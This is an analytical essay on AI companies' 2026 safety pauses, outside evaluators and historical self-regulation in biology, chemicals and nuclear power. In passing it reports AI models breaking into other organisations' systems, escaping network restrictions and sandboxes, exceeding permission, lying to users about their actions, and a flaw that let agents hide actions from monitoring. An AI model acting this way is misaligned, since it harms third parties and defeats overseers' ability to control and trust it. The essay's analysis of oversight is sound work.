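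Several of the pauses followed incidents in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, such as breaking into other organisations' systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported such incidents since July, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, a model practises tasks and the developer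 rewards success. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout.

The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI had been quicker to announce its concerns about Astra, on 7 August. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official told Axios the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the model. The official's account confirms that OpenAI had a plan but does not specify which work stopped.

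The August pause is the clearest case of a company slowing down as its own framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework required a pause at the Critical level, and that OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra had reached that level. But OpenAI paused only part of the work and decided for itself when that work was safe to resume. Twenty-five days after its first warning, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI kept its commitment, which had never required a long halt.

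The framework may not be the only reason OpenAI stopped work. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it had stopped the work in its research clusters because of the break-in. A company whose models had just attacked another business would probably stop some work even without a framework.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring system detected the problem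 fast enough for the new standard, but OpenAI seems to have responded much too slowly, unless it didn't class the alert as serious.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It announced the pause on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which seems to count from the day of the incident. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before restarting, so the pause had a practical benefit beyond public relations.

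The pause did not extend to OpenAI's products. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), from Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims, reports that OpenAI released another model, also at the Critical level for cyberattacks, four days after announcing the pause. OpenAI could therefore keep earning money and competing for customers while it repaired its research systems.

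### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and gave users a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI said this decision was separate from the training pause, which concerned other models.

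In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes the decision and OpenAI's openness about it. He quotes the Journal's report that OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more RL and build later models from it. So OpenAI gave up a release but kept much of the work behind it. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers still had a recent model to use.

Altman told CNBC that withholding the model was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He may well be right, but that makes the case a weaker test of restraint. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and lies about it, so a company with no concern about catastrophic risk might have withheld the model too. A harder test would be whether a company withholds a model that customers like but that fails an evaluation for dangerous abilities.

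### Anthropic slows down without an accident

Anthropic had already held some things back before November, including its Mythos model. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These steps had different effects on the race, because pausing RL environments can slow a model's progress, while halting evaluations mostly leaves the company knowing less about what its models can do.

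On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that he was asking for more time between advances in capability and their deployment, not for training to stop. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, replied by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

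Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, contained something closer to an answer. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic had taken or would take four steps:

- It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.
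- It pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models.
- It would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors.

Amodei said that no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted the pre-training delay. This makes the delay better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will slow down before something forces it to. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

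Anthropic is using the time for work that takes people away from its next model. It moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from RL, pre-training and inference, to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The staff moves suggest that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity, because it could have announced a delay without reassigning its engineers. But the number of issues fixed is weak evidence of how much safer Anthropic became, because it doesn't show how serious they were.

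The release hold is harder to assess because neither CNN nor Reuters reported when it began or what would end it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report, notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The length of the delay to internal deployment is also unreported. That delay may matter more near human level than the release hold, because a company can still use a model in its own research while holding back its release.

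### How much of a lead did they give up?

Amodei wrote that the six weeks were "very substantial in a race" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over the main Chinese developers at no more than six to twelve months. If "a few months" means three, the pauses with a known length compare with those leads as follows:

| Pause | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
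|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause, August | 14 days | 15% | 8% |
| OpenAI's pause, September | 11 days | 12% | 6% |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | At least 42 days | 46% | 23% |

So Amodei's description is fair for Anthropic's delay, which could use up nearly half of a lead over an American rival, but OpenAI's pauses were much smaller.

These percentages probably overstate how much progress the companies lost, because other work continued. Anthropic's researchers could still design experiments and improve existing models before pre-training began. OpenAI's smaller training runs in August may have produced results it needed for the large run anyway. A pause delays the next model by the full length of the pause only if the rest of the work couldn't proceed without the paused work.

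The table also leaves out costs that continued after the pauses. Suppose the inference subject to OpenAI's extra 20% monitoring cost had used a quarter of its computing power. The same work would cost 5% more in total, and on a fixed budget OpenAI would get about 5% less done, equivalent to losing 17 days a year. The quarter is an assumption, but it shows how a permanent safeguard could reduce output more than the pause that attracted the headlines. OpenAI also said its stricter security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

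Anthropic's 14-day wait is a different kind of burden, because it applies again with each new model that advances the frontier. If a new generation takes three months, a two-week wait makes the cycle 15% longer at most. If AI eventually shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. But a fixed wait restrains a company more as its research speeds up, so the burden is small now and would grow by the stage when pessimists expect promises to fail. Anthropic calls the rule experimental and could shorten the wait then, though Amodei said he might lengthen it.

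Reuters noted that Amodei himself had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and attributed the gap to pressure from investors and the race. On the same three-month cycle, a 90-day wait would nearly double the time between generations. If Amodei meant the longer period as a rule for every developer, as the essay's proposals for legislation suggest, the difference between the two periods roughly measures how much competition limits restraint. In that case, Anthropic was willing to wait alone for between a sixth and a quarter of the time it thought everyone should wait. Gan's model predicts a gap in that direction.

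The two leads Amodei describes also indicate that American rivals constrain the companies much more than China does. In his September essay, he wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. By his figures, that lead would allow a delay of at least six months in many cases, about four times as long as the one Anthropic has announced. Competition with China is a good reason for Anthropic not to stop indefinitely, but it doesn't explain why the delay was six weeks instead of twelve.

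### What rivals did

On 12 September, it briefly seemed that all the leading companies might slow down together. Within nine hours of Amodei's first essay, Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing the frontier, and Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of them promised that day to delay a particular model, though Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do.

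Google's conduct is the best evidence of what a competitor does when another company pauses. Google seems not to have paused training in autumn 2026, even though it had disclosed on 18 September that its models had broken into three companies during a test in May. The disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) described initial access as restricted.

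Google probably planned the launch long before OpenAI's pause, so the launch doesn't show that Google took advantage of a rival's caution. But Google didn't visibly delay anything in response to the pause either. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a credible commitment slows rivals. OpenAI's unplanned 11-day stop wasn't such a commitment, and a rival could hardly have rearranged its research in that time.

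Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can evidently hold back its own model while opposing limits on the pace of the whole industry.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic had a good opportunity to show similar restraint. Mowshowitz argued that Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear advantage, and suggested that it release no new model at the Opus or Mythos level until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or another developer caught up. Anthropic kept updating its top models, then paused general releases by the end of November. The pause was partial and late, and Anthropic didn't describe it as a response to OpenAI.

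It is still unclear whether either company lost customers because of the pauses. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei described "costly delays", but neither seems to have published a figure. No one appears to have measured a pause's effect on market share either. That effect would be difficult to detect because customers buy finished models. A training pause in September might not affect them until a later model arrived late, and by then other releases and price changes would also have affected sales.

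### Stopping without being able to see the others

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. They wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gave the September pause as an example. In August, Altman had said that the whole field would need to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. By November, OpenAI was emphasising the disadvantage to companies that are more cautious than others. It seemed to find acting alone harder, though it had not withdrawn its offer to do so.

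Other companies had the same difficulty with OpenAI. It resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Le Recul was still describing the pause as indefinite on the day it ended. For 22 days, twice as long as the pause, a rival relying on public statements could have thought that OpenAI was still paused. If Anthropic had stopped in return, it could have lost three weeks to a competitor that was already training again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delays like this make it harder for companies to hold back together.

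Outside checks were limited, and OpenAI had restarted training on its own judgment. Three weeks later, on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that an earlier pilot review had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

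A delay like Anthropic's is also hard to check because it depends on a private plan. Outsiders can't tell whether the next model would have started pre-training in November, or whether technical problems would have pushed it into January anyway. Anthropic's share-sale filing in October reportedly disclosed a delay of more than a month, which gives the claim some support. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the company had more reason to be accurate there than in an essay. METR's evaluators might eventually be able to confirm the schedule, but the findings they published in November were about how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

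OpenAI did make itself easier to observe in one way, by publishing its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It did so despite considering the figures commercially sensitive. Rivals could use them to help judge how capable OpenAI's models are, but not to find out whether OpenAI had paused or what safeguards it was using.

### Danger, politics and the stock market

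On a hopeful reading, companies became more careful when they saw the danger for themselves. OpenAI had not paused development for safety reasons before August 2026, but then did so twice in two months. Anthropic chose a longer delay while it was concluding that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. If commitments simply weakened as AI improved, pauses should have been more common in 2023, when companies had less to lose by pausing. Anthropic's delay came nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did, so a company can act more strictly even after loosening its written rules.

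OpenAI's behaviour after September fits this reading less well, because a company that stops out of fear should stay slow while the danger remains. In November, two months after it resumed training, OpenAI wrote that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor" as they grew more capable. OpenAI might answer that it had fixed the specific weaknesses that led to the pause and that its new safeguards were adequate for current models. Even so, a stop of only 11 days is what one would expect if a long one had become too damaging to the company.

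A visible accident also gives a company reasons to pause other than preventing a catastrophe. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might complain, sue or ask a regulator to act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause, and the midterm elections were less than two months away when Amodei published his first essay. If political pressure was the main cause, the pauses are evidence that outsiders can still influence companies at this level of capability, but the companies might start racing again once the pressure eases.

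Anthropic's delay also overlapped with its stock-market listing. It disclosed the delay before the shares began trading on 19 November, and 11 days later published the essay explaining it. That day the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. CNN put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $200 billion, more than twice the $81 billion that the listing raised. A sceptic could say that Anthropic lost nothing by slowing down, and that its restraint was good marketing for a newly listed company.

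The share price doesn't prove that. Investors had known about the training delay since October, so it wasn't news on 30 November. The shares were also too volatile for one day's gain to show what investors thought of the delay. They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before and then recovered to $91.88, a rise of more than 10% before anyone had read the essay. Investors may have liked Anthropic's caution, expected its proposals for regulation to hurt its competitors more, or returned to AI shares after a sell-off.

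## How voluntary safety rules fared in other industries

The pauses of 2026 provide only a short record, but other fields have longer ones. Biologists, chemical companies and nuclear plant operators all adopted safety rules that they had largely written themselves. In one case, a laboratory was close to a major success while one of these rules stood in its way. A lawsuit later revealed that laboratory's notes and letters, and nobody yet has this kind of evidence for an AI company.

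### Biologists stop work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might spread dangerous genes. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, called for a halt to certain experiments until scientists had assessed the hazards. The committee invited 150 people to a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where attendees drafted safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, adopted the draft as interim rules on the day the meeting ended and issued full guidelines in June 1976.

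*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote for a federal bioethics commission in 1997, reports that nobody is known to have broken the voluntary moratorium. He thinks scientists complied at first because they worried about the hazard, and later also because a breach could have made them lose public trust and threatened their research.

The 1974 moratorium on gene-splicing experiments is probably the best precedent for competing researchers holding back together. But it covered only some experiments and lasted only about seven months, until a planned meeting. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a quiet violation could have gone unnoticed. There was also little money in gene splicing yet. Genentech, which would try to sell products made with the technique, wasn't founded until 1976.

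### The race for the insulin gene

By early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco was racing Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and another at the City of Hope Hospital to clone the insulin gene. This meant copying the gene inside bacteria, a step towards making human insulin for diabetics. Scientists could carry the gene into a bacterium on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the NIH guidelines specified which plasmids they could use. An NIH committee reviewed each new plasmid, and the NIH director then had to certify it.

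These rules were a condition of federal grants, so they were no longer purely voluntary. They still relied on trust, because each university supervised its own laboratories.

UCSF scientists had designed the most convenient plasmid themselves. It was called pBR322, and in January the NIH committee provisionally approved it while waiting for more data. The news reached Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher at UCSF, by telephone. He took approval to mean permission, and his department chair, William Rutter, agreed without checking. Cook-Deegan's account and the court findings that he reprints give this sequence:

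| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–17 January | The NIH committee provisionally approves pBR322, and Ullrich soon starts using it |
| 4 February | Ullrich and colleagues learn that the NIH director hasn't certified it |
| 1 March | An NIH official confirms this to Howard Goodman, who runs the laboratory |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| 9–15 March | Goodman discusses the work with two companies, Eli Lilly and Genentech |
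| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria, by UCSF's account |
| 18 April | NIH certifies a different plasmid, pMB9 |
| 9 May | Rutter submits a paper on the gene that names pMB9 as the plasmid |
| 27 May | The university files for a patent |
| 7 July | NIH certifies pBR322 |
| 30 September | The journal *Science* reveals the breach |

Nobody disputes that the breach began as a mistake, but the scientists' conduct after 4 February is harder to excuse. UCSF's own biosafety committee concluded that they made no new clones after that date but kept growing and examining the existing ones, and it found "no satisfactory explanation" for this. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised the problem, although by their own dates they had taken 43 days.

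They also kept the matter quiet. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Rutter phoned NIH's deputy director and later testified that the two had decided against a formal disclosure. Neither Rutter nor Goodman told the university's biosafety committee, whose chairman heard rumours in May through a laboratory technician.

The Senate held hearings that November on whether the law should cover all recombinant DNA research, including privately funded work. Rutter testified that the use of pBR322 had no commercial motive and that the patent application did not depend on it. The hearings did not disprove either claim, and the university and NIH both closed their investigations without further action.

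A federal judge reached a different conclusion in December 1995, after the university sued Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. The judge found that the scientists had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February, that the published data came from pBR322, and that Rutter "was not candid" with the senators. In registered letters of March 1977, Rutter and Goodman had told each other that they were keeping the purified DNA, but at the trial they testified that they had destroyed it. The judge didn't believe them.

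Lilly's expert on the data, Gilbert, might have been biased, because he had led the competing Harvard team. But Ullrich himself and the university's expert both agreed that at least one of the matches between the two sets of data was highly unlikely to be chance.

The university contested these findings. In 1997 the Federal Circuit, in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, reversed the ruling that the scientists' conduct made the patents unenforceable. It still ruled for Lilly, partly because the description of the rat gene in the application the scientists had hurried to file didn't amount to a description of the human one.

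### How closely this fits the pessimists' argument

Biologists in the same field kept a safety rule in 1974 but did not fully follow one in 1977, when a prize was close. By then, obeying the rule also meant a long delay in a race that people followed by the day. Counting from the committee's meeting in January, UCSF would have had to wait three months to use the plasmid pMB9 or nearly six to use pBR322. The Crimson reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments, but UCSF may have had better methods. The judge thought it impossible to know whether UCSF would still have been first had it obeyed the rules.

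Other things had changed besides the prize. By 1977 scientists increasingly doubted that the experiments were dangerous, and they were right about pBR322, which tests that spring put among the safest plasmids available. The rule was also easier to get wrong than a simple halt, and the NIH office that ran it was badly understaffed. Yi (2025) finds that by the late 1970s complaints about how regulation and patents affected competition were overshadowing concern about safety. So the case shows scientists bending a rule they thought unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have done if they had been afraid of the experiments.

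Not everyone who doubted the dangers broke the rules, though. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School called the dangers imaginary, yet investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the guidelines. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months over a missing document, a heavier penalty than anyone at UCSF received for an actual breach.

The threat of legislation gave scientists a good reason to obey the guidelines, but after UCSF broke them, it also gave the university and NIH a reason to say nothing. Time's *Doomsday* describes the Carter administration asking Congress for federal restrictions on the research. Cook-Deegan thinks that if news of the breach had come out in the spring of 1977, it might have led to a much stricter law.

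UCSF hid its breach because it could not change the rule. AI companies have less need for secrecy because they can rewrite their own rules. If a government took that power away, they would probably rewrite fewer rules and hide more breaches, which is an argument for pairing any common rule with inspections.

The other known breach of the guidelines was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy while a committee at his university was still considering his proposal. He had resisted outside review at home because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. These penalties probably deterred other biologists, but they came only after rumours of the experiment had reached NIH and a newspaper had published the story.

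### Chemical companies without sanctions

The chemical industry adopted voluntary safety rules in calmer conditions, when companies were not competing for a decisive advantage. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

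Such codes often start this way. Nash compared them and found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Responsible Care specified what companies should work on but not how much they should achieve. Each firm set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no company for falling short.

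King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the emissions that American law requires factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, which owned roughly a third of the plants.

Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that counts as an emergency. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. Big plants also emit more than small ones, so they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business, then averaged the results for each company.

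Members of the programme started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and their relative performance then improved more slowly. The industry as a whole began cleaning up faster after 1990 because companies outside the programme did, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

The evidence that the programme did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, though, so this comparison rested on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The study measured only toxic emissions, so the programme could have improved other things, such as emergency planning.

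*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways a voluntary programme can fail. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones, members may make less effort once they have joined, and companies may leave others to repair the industry's reputation. The finding that dirtier firms joined more often is consistent with the first problem, although King and Lenox saw no sign that such firms were rushing to join as the years passed.

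In these industries, voluntary promises without inspection or penalties did little, even when companies were not racing for a historic reward. So if AI companies fail to keep their promises, the approach of human-level AI is not necessarily the reason.

The industry later changed the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as replying to the research that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks. Basta, writing in the trade press, calls mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable for an industry under such financial strain. These are changes in procedure, and King and Lenox's data, which end in 1996, can't show whether outside certification reduced members' pollution.

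### Nuclear plants and the regulator behind them

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at one another's plants. In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care.

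Operators who ignored INPO risked embarrassment in front of their colleagues and action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The industry also had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a plant that spent time on safety had little reason to fear that a rival would overtake it. This may be the most important difference from AI, where companies might resist the same inspections far more if each week of delay helped a competitor.

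INPO's share of the credit is uncertain because the Commission regulated the same plants throughout, and the history of one industry can't separate the two influences. That history does show that a voluntary body can be useful when backed by a regulator, but not that companies can be left to police themselves.

### What separated the rules that held

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists what effective programmes share, according to King. They can discipline their members through the threat of law or pressure from campaigners. They judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and they have a forum for changing the rules.

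INPO had most of what is on this list, and Responsible Care had little of it in its first years. The insulin case fits the list less well, because there was a powerful threat of law and NIH could have withdrawn federal money from the scientists who broke the rule. But NIH lacked independent information. The director of the office that ran the guidelines apparently learned of the breach when a journalist telephoned in September, six months after Rutter had told the deputy director. A regulator that wants its system to look successful may be reluctant to find violations, so the people who check need some independence from the regulator as well as from the laboratories.

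Scientists' belief in the danger seems to have mattered too. The 1974 moratorium had no inspectors or penalties, but it held while scientists were worried and the wait was short. Cook-Deegan suspects that biologists would have broken the later guidelines more often if they had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful. NIH could revise its rules as evidence accumulated, which probably helped them survive. In this field at least, relaxing a rule was often the right response to learning that the danger was small.

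However, these conditions tended to occur together, and there are too few cases to tell which of them mattered. Only the biologists' rules were tested during a race for a discovery. Most of the scientists seem to have obeyed them, but some of those closest to the discovery did not.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI has few leading developers, which should make cooperation easier. Each can watch its rivals more closely than a chemical firm could watch 1,500, and each has more to lose if the whole industry's reputation suffers. But the insulin race also had few competitors, and one group still broke the guidelines.

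The historical cases look more reassuring than they should, because the competitors had less to win. UCSF's rivals could lose the race and still go on to clone other genes. If automated research let the first AI company pull steadily further ahead, the temptation to break the rules would be much greater than anything Ullrich or Rutter faced. But an AI executive who fears a catastrophe has a reason for caution that the UCSF scientists lacked, since they had good grounds for thinking their shortcut was harmless.

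Governments also have less leverage over AI companies than NIH had over biologists. NIH could stop funding research, whereas AI companies raise their own money. The US government lacked this leverage over research on in vitro fertilisation, because it refused to fund the research for most of two decades and the work continued in private clinics. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1988 that the refusal had removed the government's most direct means of influencing the work.

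Voluntary AI commitments are also hard to test. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required factories to report their emissions whether or not they had joined, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable public record of what AI companies do with their unreleased models. Without one, a programme could fail for years while its members' own reports looked excellent.

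Some AI risks would also affect everyone at once, so discovering a breach late would be less useful. The chemical industry could change its programme after a decade of poor results, and NIH could punish Cline after his patients had survived. It took 18 years for a court to examine the UCSF notebooks, but the delay did no physical harm because the plasmid was safe. If a company hid a similar breach involving a dangerous model, the damage might be done long before anyone read its records.

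## What would make a promise hold under pressure

Nuclear plant operators accepted inspections by their peers partly because a regulator could act on the results. AI companies made their promises without inspectors or much of a regulator, though both began to appear in 2026. Four remedies are now in use or under discussion: outside inspection, a capability threshold shared by all developers, public agreements that nobody can enforce, and law. They address different reasons a promise might fail as AI nears human level. The reward for being first may grow, punishment may come too late, safety work may take longer, and companies may be unable to see what their rivals are doing.

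### Inspectors inside the company

Inspection mainly helps companies see what their rivals are doing. In the repeated game described earlier, suppose a company gains 5 a round by breaking its promise and rivals take four rounds to notice. An inspector who reports the breach at once lowers the weight the company must put on the future to keep its promise from 0.84 to 0.50. But a company can still break its promise under inspection if the gain is large enough. When the gain is 30, the same inspector lowers the required weight only from 0.98 to 0.93.

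Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work itself. The choice is awkward because a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

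Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to what Amodei promised. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the right to block them and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

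Training schedules don't seem to fall into any of those categories, so if Anthropic announced a pause and quietly ended it, METR could presumably say so. By contrast, when OpenAI resumed training in October, its rivals didn't find out for 22 days. But METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit that does narrower biosafety reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

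OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six researchers for four months, who can speak only to staff OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run, and a narrower survey than METR had proposed |
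| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The METR and Apollo investigations are serious, and both organisations are credible. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers can at least know where the gaps are.

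Altman had promised more than this. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support most of the article's criticism.

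Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also think the company has retreated from Altman's pledge. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and they argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, writes that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. If so, other employees may hesitate to speak to evaluators, even when OpenAI permits it.

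OpenAI says it designed the terms with the evaluators' help, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no settled norms yet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that OpenAI calls this a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. Security is a fair concern, because someone could steal a model through an outsider with broad access. But security concerns don't explain why no evaluator will check whether OpenAI follows its own rules, when Anthropic seems to let METR check whether Anthropic follows its rules.

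More access wouldn't solve every problem with inspections. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". As AI does more of a company's work, the records will keep growing, and inspectors may have to rely on AI systems much like the ones they are inspecting. Inspectors also can't stop a company from breaking its promise. They can warn rivals and the public that it has done so, but others have to impose any consequences.

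### A threshold that every developer shares

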